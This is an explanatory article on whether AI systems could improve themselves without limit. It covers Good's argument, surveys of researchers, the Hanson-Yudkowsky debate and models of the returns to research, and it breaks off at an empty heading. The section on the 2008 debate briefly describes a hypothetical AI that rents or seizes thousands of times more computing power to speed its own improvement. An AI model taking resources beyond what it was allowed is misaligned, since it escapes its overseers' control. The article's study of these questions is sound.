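# Expert disagreement about whether AI systems can improve their own intelligence without limit

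## What it would mean for AI to improve itself without limit

In recursive self-improvement, an artificial intelligence (AI) system builds a better successor, which builds a better one in turn. For decades this was a thought experiment, since no program could do much of the work. That changed with language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can write prose and computer code. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. Those companies also give AI systems a growing share of AI research, meaning all the work of making better AI systems, including coding, experiments, data and training.

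Experts disagree about whether this feedback could lead to runaway improvement. An intelligence explosion is a large, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, a slow one lasts many years, and one that takes two or three years falls in between. A takeoff does not require acceleration, so it could in principle happen at a steady pace, without an intelligence explosion.

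### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He supposed that someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed this machine, a machine better than any that people can design would also be better than this one. The successor could design a better machine in the same way, and as the process repeated, human intelligence would fall far behind.

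Good named the result an "intelligence explosion" and described the first such machine as "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations leave out that proviso, but the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who introduced the word "singularity" for such an event, includes it in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more probable than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but closer about the design, since he expected "vast artificial neural circuitry" and today's leading models are artificial neural networks.

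In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as numbered premises to see which one it depends on most. He identified what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis fails if intelligence has an upper limit, or if each generation adds less than the one before. It also fails if intelligence and design ability are not closely linked, because a more intelligent system then need not be a better designer.

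Some critics deny that intelligence is a single, measurable thing. Chalmers thought the argument could do without that assumption. It needs only some ability that, as it increases, makes a system proportionately better at building systems with even more of it. One of his examples was programming. An explosion in programming skill would matter to the extent that other abilities, such as doing science, rise with it. This version fits present-day AI fairly well, because writing code is among the things language models do best, and it is still disputed whether other abilities follow.

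### How companies build a frontier model

Good pictured one machine designing another. What happens today involves a whole company. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into engineering and research in *When AI builds itself* (2026). In rough order, it goes like this:

1. Researchers come up with ideas. An idea might be a change to the structure of the neural network, a new source of data, or a better way to grade the model's answers during training.
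2. Engineers turn the idea into code, which has to run reliably on thousands of chips at once.
3. The team tries the idea in small experiments. It trains little models with and without the change and extrapolates from the difference to full size. These experiments use up compute, the computing power that the company also needs for training its models and running them for customers.
4. The company commits to a long training run. The model works through an enormous body of text and other data, and the run adjusts the billions of numbers, or "weights", that determine how it behaves. Such a run can take three months or more.
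5. Further training makes the result useful. In one important method the model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Engineers also build the "harness", the tools, memory and instructions that let the model carry out long tasks.
6. Testers measure what the model can do and how safely it behaves. Depending on the results, the company releases it, trains it further or goes back to an earlier step.

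AI can speed up some parts of AI development far more easily than others. Writing code in ten minutes instead of a day does not by itself shorten a three-month training run. A bottleneck is a step or input that limits the whole process however much the others improve, and much of the argument about runaway improvement is over which steps are bottlenecks and for how long. Small experiments are one possible bottleneck. As Chan and colleagues note, researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, but small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

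The generation time is how long one full turn of the loop takes, from one AI system to its successor. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that it varies widely with what is being improved. An AI system can redesign a harness in seconds. A better version of the long training run takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Companies can avoid some of the wait by giving an existing model further rounds of training, though nobody knows how much improvement that will bring. Ord expects the quickest loops to stop producing improvements early if everything else stays the same, since a harness is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

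### What the "self" refers to

When a Claude or GPT model does AI research, it writes code, prepares data, builds tools and runs experiments. The results pass through the company's research process into a different model, so none of these steps involves a model rewriting itself. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) therefore asks what exactly the "self" in "self-improvement" is.

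Many researchers use "self-improvement" without requiring that a system modify itself. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, use "self" only to mean that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres together, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Ord counts both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for a system that takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes and then works in its revised form.

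*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that they use "self-improvement" for everything from a model that corrects its own draft to systems that conduct AI research. Nearly all the papers study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed external test. Few study open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the test or the process by which it improves. A model that revises its answers until they pass a test improves those answers without getting better at building models.

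Salvaggio also points out that a self-improvement loop needs a signal that separates improvements from other changes, and quotes the survey's description of every such loop as "a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". For code and mathematics, the signal is easy to get because a computer can check the answer, but no such check exists for choosing a good research question. Salvaggio compares a loop with no fresh input to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker until only a howl is left.

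Salvaggio's main evidence is an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run a study and evaluate the results, and the human researchers then graded them. Salvaggio says the agents coped with the engineering but failed badly at the rest. By his account, they did not take feedback and kept following obviously fruitless paths.

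This is a real difficulty for a loop with no people in it. It is a weaker objection to the loops that companies run now, because staff still choose many of the questions, and experiments and customers keep supplying new information. Some research judgement is also within AI's reach. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted better than human experts, in some situations, which research ideas would succeed. Still, Salvaggio is right that it matters where one draws the boundary of the system that improves itself. If that system is a company, with its staff, chips and power supply, it can improve only as fast as those allow.

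### Four separate claims

People who say AI is improving itself may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that AI helps to improve AI, which hardly anyone disputes. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. Genewein and colleagues add older examples, such as software that searches for better network designs and AI tools that help lay out chips.

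A much larger claim is that the feedback sustains itself without people. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not yet happened and was not inevitable. Other companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to better models, so two firms can both announce recursive self-improvement and mean quite different things. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, estimated at least a 60% chance that a system able to build its successor with no human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. A rising share of work done by AI does not show that this will happen, because the last few tasks that need a person could hold up the rest.

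Another claim is that progress accelerates. In Chan and colleagues' account, better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems. But new discoveries tend to get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, defined as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

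Acceleration and autonomy need separate evidence. AI self-improvement that involved no people could still slow down if each generation was harder to improve than the last. Progress could also speed up considerably while people still made every important decision.

The boldest claim is that improvement has no upper bound. None of the other claims implies it, as two short series of numbers show.

Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a series of AI systems in which each generation improves on the last by half as large a percentage as before: 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. If the first system has an ability of 100 on some scale, the next three have abilities of 110, 115.5 and about 118.4. Even if this continues forever, with every generation better than the one before, the total gain is only about 21%, and no system reaches 122.

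The other series comes from a toy model that the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. AI systems design the computer chips they run on, so each time chip speed doubles, they work twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. In the model, speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. If there is a physical limit at 32 times the starting speed, the fifth doubling, which takes about six weeks, reaches it shortly before the end of year four, and progress stops. Someone watching the trend would see only acceleration until then. At the original pace, the same five doublings would have taken ten years.

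Most present-day proponents expect something like this burst, with a much higher limit. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes in literally infinite growth, and notes that even Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*, found it hard to reconcile with a finite world. In the course Ord considers more likely, progress starts at the pace human researchers can manage and speeds up as AI shortens the loop. It holds at some very high rate once the loop cannot get any shorter, then slows as the system nears a ceiling. Chan and colleagues, who take an explosion seriously enough to call for urgent government preparation, say in a note that computational and physical limits must eventually bring *r* below 1, the level under which progress fades.

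These authors argue that acceleration could last long enough to carry AI far past human ability. To weaken that claim, a critic has to show that the ceiling on intelligence is low, or that self-improvement slows well before reaching it. Proving that infinite intelligence is impossible would not be enough.

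## Who expects runaway improvement and who doubts it

Many software engineers doubt that an AI system could keep improving itself, and they may seem well placed to judge because they improve complicated programs for a living. If doubt reliably grew with experience, that would be some reason to doubt a fast takeoff, but there is little evidence that it does.

### A chart of forecasters

*Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software* plots how fast a takeoff various forecasters expected against the years each had worked on commercial software. Brian Tomasik, who had spent four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, first made the chart in 2014. Speed here means whether society has time to respond and rival projects have time to compete.

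Tomasik used some guesswork to place people on the chart. Elon Musk had predicted human-level AI within a few years and was very worried about what would follow, so Tomasik assumed that Musk expected a fast takeoff. Bill Gates had worked full time at Microsoft for about 33 years, but Tomasik counted roughly 20 because Gates spent so much of that time running a business. Tomasik did not count years in academic computer science.

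People with long careers in software mostly expected a slow takeoff, and those who expected a fast one tended to have few years in the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in a fast takeoff, had about two and a half years, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, seems to have had none. Dean Horak, with 37 years, thought AI would arrive gradually and become part of people's lives as it did. But Paul Christiano, then a graduate student, thought a sudden leap to superhuman AI very unlikely, and Richard Loosemore, who had written software for about three decades, expected the process to be rapid.

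Tomasik warned readers that the chart took a few hours to make and is "not particularly trustworthy". The sample is mainly people whose views Tomasik happened to know. Working in software for more than a few years may add little insight, and people who do the daily work may think less about the big picture. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made that last point to Tomasik by comparing them to Uber drivers, who say no or don't know what the question is about when asked whether self-driving cars worry them.

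Readers who discussed the chart online raised further objections. It showed 16 people at the time (23 after later additions), while thousands work in the field. Tomasik had also drawn it on a hunch after noticing a few striking examples, and anyone who follows up enough hunches will find some patterns that are due to chance.

Age could explain the pattern as well as experience does. One reader plotted the nine birth years that were easy to find and saw that the younger people expected faster takeoffs. The link looked weaker when the plot included more of the group. Since older people have usually worked longer, a sample this small cannot separate the two explanations.

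Social circles may also influence people's views. Tomasik describes two loose camps. One formed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, two organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its members were mostly in their 20s and 30s, gave a fast takeoff a relatively high probability and admired elegant mathematics. The other formed around Humanity+ and similar groups that favour using technology to enhance people. Its members were somewhat older, leaned towards a slow takeoff and were more impressed by messy, complex systems. People in the same circle read and persuade each other, so 23 opinions may reflect far fewer independent judgements.

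### Surveys of AI researchers

A larger survey from about the same time allows a better test. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers collected in 2012 and 2013 from four groups, with 170 replies to 549 invitations. Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They asked how likely it was that AI far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. A fast takeoff, lasting only months, would fall within the two years, so the typical respondent gave it at most a 10% chance.

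The groups differed a good deal:

| Group | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Participants at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

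The most cited authors were older and more senior than the average academic, and they gave the lowest figures, as the chart would suggest. But most of the people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) also did technical work, and they gave the highest figures. Unlike the most cited authors, they wanted the field to return to building general AI. The philosophy and theory group mostly did no technical work and were often critical of claims of easy progress, but their answers fell in between. In this survey, commitment to general AI predicts people's answers better than technical experience does.

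The overall median also leans towards the enthusiasts, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Some sceptics declined to take part on principle, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To check whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that non-respondents expected human-level AI later than respondents did. But three answers are very few, and the comparison covered only when human-level AI would arrive, not how fast progress would be afterwards.

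*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey to ask about an intelligence explosion. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, though each person saw only some of the questions. They defined human-level AI as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of human-level AI, and a 60% chance within thirty.

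The two-year figure is the same as it was a decade earlier, although the questions are not identical. The median answers about an intelligence explosion also did not change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same period, the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. As a group, researchers came to expect human-level AI much sooner, but they did not become more confident that it would quickly lead to AI far beyond human level.

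AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to judge an argument for an intelligence explosion, which holds that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who answered, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Support would presumably be lower for the stronger claim that an explosion would take only months.

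Grace and colleagues found that neither years in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect on when people expected human-level AI. That comparison covered only about 200 people and again concerned arrival dates, not runaway improvement. The survey also found that more experienced participants were slightly less worried. Of all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, compared with 48% of those who had spent twenty years or more in their field. This is at best an indirect sign of doubt about speed, because someone can expect a fast takeoff and think it will go well.

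Experience in software is different from experience in AI. In a 2026 survey of people who build AI products, the software company Notion and its partners found that 51% of respondents with at least ten years in software had three years or fewer in AI. A veteran engineer may know a great deal about why large programs break but have little more experience of AI than a recent graduate.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the concern that the big survey may lean towards an alarmist view. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, so the sample could easily be skewed that way. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by offering $50 and by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. Fewer than 8% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive, so committed believers can hardly have dominated.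 A more serious problem for the question of self-improvement is that people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among those who did not reply, so the survey is least informative about the views of the people closest to the newest systems.

Between November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* surveyed experts on AI or its effects, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about AI-driven research. The two groups mostly agreed. Where they differed, the experts tended to predict more progress, and even so the median expert underestimated how soon models would improve on a test of hard programming problems. This runs against the idea that people who know more about AI are more sceptical. However, it is weak evidence about a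 takeoff, because the experts included economists and policy researchers, and the questions covered topics such as test scores, hiring and data centres.

### Laboratories and universities

None of these surveys covers people's reasons in much detail. The best source for those is Field, Douglas and Krueger's *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, four had left such companies, and nine were academics. The rest came from other technology firms and nonprofits.

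Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement, and 20 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet in 16 of the interviews, participants doubted on technical grounds that growth would be explosive. These views may seem to conflict partly because of how the interviewers defined the process. Their definition included both speeding up with each generation and eventually needing no people, so a participant could accept one part and doubt the other.

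The clearest split concerned the route to automated AI research. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought they could get there through a series of small improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome, though their views were more varied. Field and colleagues recorded several kinds of obstacle:

- Computing power came up in 11 interviews. Some participants treated it as an engineering problem that more chips would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth.
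- Five participants named data. One researcher at a frontier company saw no other limit, but thought the data would set a ceiling on how far self-improvement could go.
- Participants disagreed about how capable an AI system must be before it can improve itself without help. One laboratory researcher thought the key threshold was whether a model could judge and rank its own answers. Past that point, the time of human researchers would no longer hold progress back. Sceptics replied that without a fundamental breakthrough the system would get stuck on small refinements.

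In 15 interviews, participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder for AI. Both optimists and sceptics made this distinction. A doctoral student said it might matter so much because most ideas are mediocre, a few are enormously valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. Language models tend to learn what is typical of their data, and the valuable ideas are exceptions. Two participants instead thought that AI can produce any number of ideas and that the hard part is discarding the bad ones.

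A sceptic quoted in Der Spiegel (2026) raises a similar doubt about current systems, saying that they judge their own results so poorly that developers must check the code line by line. This weakness is evidence against a future takeoff only if there is separate reason to think it will last.

Participants from the companies explained their view of the route by pointing to what they had seen. One recalled how capable the systems had been two and four years earlier, and how the objections raised at each stage had turned out to be false. Every participant at a frontier company reported regular internal discussion of self-improvement, often encouraged by the company's leaders. An academic, by contrast, said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor said that people in universities take a lack of criticism as a lack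 of knowledge. Decades of broken promises about AI have given academics some reason to be critical.

Views may also differ by region. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies care more about useful products. Yet in the 2023 survey, researchers whose first degree was from Asia expected human-level AI about eleven years sooner than the others did. These results are compatible, since a person can expect human-level AI early and still doubt that runaway improvement will follow.

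The study's 25 participants were not a random sample. The interviewers found some by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others at workshops on related topics. Ten came through personal connections and recommendations, although the interviewers deliberately looked for people who disagreed. One author alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The study is good evidence that these arguments circulate among researchers, but it can't reliably show how many hold each view.

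### How much weight experience deserves

Some of what engineers know will still hold when AI does the engineering, and some of it may not. Long training runs, for example, do not get shorter just because AI writes the code. But a bug that took a team six weeks to find might take an AI system an hour if it could consider the whole program and test a thousand fixes at once, or the system might get stuck in the same places. No engineer has yet worked with an AI far more capable than the best human engineers, so nobody can settle the question from experience.

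This leaves room for availability bias, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A veteran engineer can recall dozens of projects that ran late and none that a superhuman programmer rescued. A commenter in the online discussion of Tomasik's chart raised this objection and also noted its weakness. The speed of self-improvement depends on how hard each improvement is and how much ability goes into making it. Engineers know a lot about how hard improvements are. People who have never built large software may know little about either factor, so it would be odd to single out the engineers as biased.

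I think the reply protects engineers from being dismissed, but it does not make their doubt decisive.

If each improvement is ten times harder to find than the last, but the AI systems doing the research become a hundred times more productive with each step, then each step takes a tenth as long as the one before and progress speeds up. If the two numbers are reversed, each step takes ten times as long and progress slows down. An engineer may therefore be right about how quickly improvements get harder to find and still not know whether progress will speed up or slow down.

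The 2023 survey offers slight evidence that people consider their own work especially hard to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they named computer and mathematical jobs most often, ahead of science and healthcare. Perhaps the researchers were right about the hardest parts of such jobs. But AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies. Looking back on the interviews in August 2026, Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that researchers at top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

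Those researchers have an advantage over outsiders because they use models before release and see how much work the models do. Anthropic's June 2026 account of AI-assisted development drew on internal data that only insiders could weigh until then. This gap in access may widen, since half of the 20 interview participants who took a clear position expected companies to keep their most research-capable models to themselves.

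Researchers at the laboratories are also a selected group. Some participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the laboratories. If so, the laboratories would be full of people who expect rapid progress even if working there had never changed anyone's mind. Sceptical participants also noted that the laboratories answer to investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems can do, and a startup founder said that they need to raise another $20 billion every year. One laboratory researcher thought that academics, by contrast, could lose funding for even discussing such ideas.

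Former employees of frontier companies offer a partial check on whether current staff are too confident, because they have worked inside these companies but no longer depend on them for a salary. The four in the interviews had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research is. This fits the suspicion of overconfidence, but the sample is small, and some may have left because they already had doubts. A better test would follow the same people for years to see whether working with stronger AI changes their minds. The panel behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* makes this kind of comparison possible, but the first question it repeated was about AI's effect on society by 2040, not the speed of a takeoff.

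Until such evidence exists, practitioners are most useful for what they can report about particular steps, such as what breaks, what takes time and what a model still cannot do. Their overall judgments deserve less weight, except perhaps when they go against their own group's leanings. Field and colleagues found examples of this among both academics and company researchers. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and a researcher at a frontier company rejected the idea that self-improvement will one day suddenly start working, expecting a much more gradual change.

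## The case for runaway self-improvement

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, spent several weeks arguing on a blog about whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the exchange. Proponents today start from the same feedback loop as Yudkowsky, but their argument depends much less on a single brilliant discovery.

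### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point "go FOOM", meaning that within weeks or even hours, one project's system would become far more intelligent than anything else on Earth.

People used the brains that natural selection gave them to develop science and technology, but they could not use what they learned to rewire those brains. The argument for runaway self-improvement begins with the possibility that an AI system could make such changes to itself. For example, a programmer might ask it for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. If the system uses such a method itself, it can install the improved version and work on the next problem with a better memory.

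Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount every year, while one who reinvests it gets compound growth. Human knowledge had already grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. If the minds doing the research also improved, Yudkowsky thought it would be odd for progress to follow the same curve, and that it should either stall or explode. Steady growth would require improvements to get harder at exactly the rate at which the system got better at finding them, which Yudkowsky called a narrow "keyhole".

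A self-improving system can stall. EURISKO, an early program that could revise its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stopped improving. Yudkowsky argued that it stalled because it was far less capable than the people who wrote it, and that an intelligence explosion would come once a system could do AI theory as well as its builders.

Yudkowsky saw evidence in human evolution that returns would not diminish too early. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of human size, yet people do things that are entirely beyond chimpanzees. He inferred that better minds had not become drastically harder to produce on the way up to human level, and he saw no reason for that to change just above it. Hanson countered that language let humans pass on what they learned, and that this accumulated culture could explain their lead over chimpanzees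 without any great advance in brain design.

Spare hardware could also accelerate self-improvement. Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes a slowly improving AI system that rents or seizes thousands of times more computing power. Every improvement it then finds applies to the larger total, which may be enough to turn slow progress into an intelligence explosion.

Hanson doubted that one small team could use AI to pull away from everyone else, though he did not deny that AI could make the whole economy grow much faster. His best example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team had a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, decades before most people saw any of these. If a self-improvement loop could make a small group dominant, this team had an excellent chance,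 but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson thinks minds are like cities in this respect. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to make one city suddenly far better than the rest, because a city works well when people get a great many details right.

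Hanson also distrusted the mathematics. In a real economy, dozens of things speed each other up, and together they usually produce steady exponential growth. A model that includes only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can show growth accelerating to infinity. An actual explosion requires a feedback loop much stronger than the forces that dampen it.

Yudkowsky had no measurement of that strength and declined to make numerical predictions. One reader objected that this left him no grounds for saying that a takeoff might take a day but not six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can know a target is small without predicting exactly where something will land. That is true, but the size of this target depends on how fast returns diminish, which was the point in dispute. He later studied this in *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which is about how much a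 system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky foresaw how AI would develop. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected the first human-level AI systems to be uploaded human brains, but machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading. Yudkowsky pictured a small team with deep insights and "a brain in a box in a basement", but the leading companies now employ thousands of people. According to Chan and colleagues, these companies are spending a larger share of American economic output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

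The size of these companies weakens Hanson's objection. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* in which the explosion begins with a small team whose resources are "tiny on a global scale". A company that could run millions of AI researchers would not be tiny, and it might come up with the thousands of small insights by itself.

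### A workforce of AI researchers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make this argument in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They suppose that AI systems can do every task in AI research and that the stock of computer chips stays fixed. The systems then look for better software, which here includes algorithms, training methods and data. Better software lets the same chips run more of these systems, or more capable ones, which then find further improvements.

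A self-improvement loop that runs on existing chips does not depend on new chip factories. In reality companies would keep adding chips, so assuming fixed hardware makes the case for runaway self-improvement harder to prove.

Chan and colleagues made a similar argument in September 2026. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Eth and Davidson are also co-authors, so the two papers are not independent. The prominent co-authors are evidence that leading researchers take the argument seriously, but they do not make its numbers more certain.

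Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to run about 20 million automated researchers, though the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. They put the chips' output at around 10 trillion tokens a day, where tokens are the short pieces of text that language models work with. On a test of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, about one working day for a person. Dividing the daily output by that average gives 20 million.

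This assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers will cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It also counts chips that OpenAI now needs for its customers. Forethought considers a much less favourable case, in which an AI system has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million AI systems would then do only as much work as a few thousand people. But the cost would fall as the software improved, so this would delay the huge workforce without ruling it out.

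Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers should matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people did most of the work in that feedback loop, and a faster computer did not make them think faster. In AI research, AI systems could take over more and more of the work until they did all of it.

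### How fast AI software improves

Researchers usually measure software progress by how much less compute a task takes from one year to the next. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For language models, the research group Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

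The language-model figure leaves out improvements that companies make after the main training run. Another estimate, based on the cost of running a model of a given quality, is a doubling about every 3.6 months since late 2021, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought chose a doubling time of six months as a compromise, or a fourfold gain each year. Chan and colleagues use a more recent figure of 4.5 months for training, or more than sixfold a year.

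All these figures describe doing the same thing with less compute. Progress is harder to measure when a model does something new. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model to hold conversations, and nobody knows how many doublings that was worth. Forethought thinks new capabilities have mattered more than efficiency, so its figures may understate progress.

Fast progress does not by itself imply an intelligence explosion, because the number of researchers was growing quickly too. If a field needs ever more people just to keep up its pace, adding AI researchers might only prevent a slowdown. Whether an explosion follows depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before.

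### Why the threshold is 1

Forethought uses an example to show how progress can slow down even as the AI workforce grows. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough new ideas to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to reach it. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months.

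If the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The returns to research effort, *r*, express this as a single number. The threshold follows in four steps:

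1. By definition, each time the total research done so far doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. Efficiency is therefore proportional to total research raised to the power *r*.
2. For efficiency to double once, total research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. That is four times as much if *r* is 0.5, twice as much if *r* is 1, and about 1.4 times as much if *r* is 2.
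3. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. They get through twice as much research each month.
4. The time each doubling takes is the amount of research divided by the speed of the workforce. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^(1/*r* − 1).

When *r* is 1, this factor is 1 and every doubling takes equally long. Doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1.

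In the table, the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.79 times | about 3 weeks | about 26 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 7 years | about 27 years |

Even at *r* = 1.5, progress seems to speed up only slightly at first. The second doubling takes nearly five months instead of six, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. Most of the speedup comes later, when the last five doublings take about six months in total instead of thirty.

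In the model, Yudkowsky's claim that progress must stall or explode holds only over a long enough period. Steady growth requires *r* to be exactly 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence, but values near 1 look much like steady growth for years. At *r* = 1.05 the ten doublings take about 52 months, and at *r* = 0.95 they take about 71.

The length of the first doubling also matters. Forethought guesses that the arrival of so many AI researchers would shorten it to a month or two. If it takes one month, ten doublings take a little over four months at *r* = 1.5 and about four and a half years at *r* = 0.7. At *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes longer than the last, yet the software still becomes 32 times as efficient in the first ten months. Software could therefore improve in a sudden burst even if *r* is below 1.

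### Estimates of *r*

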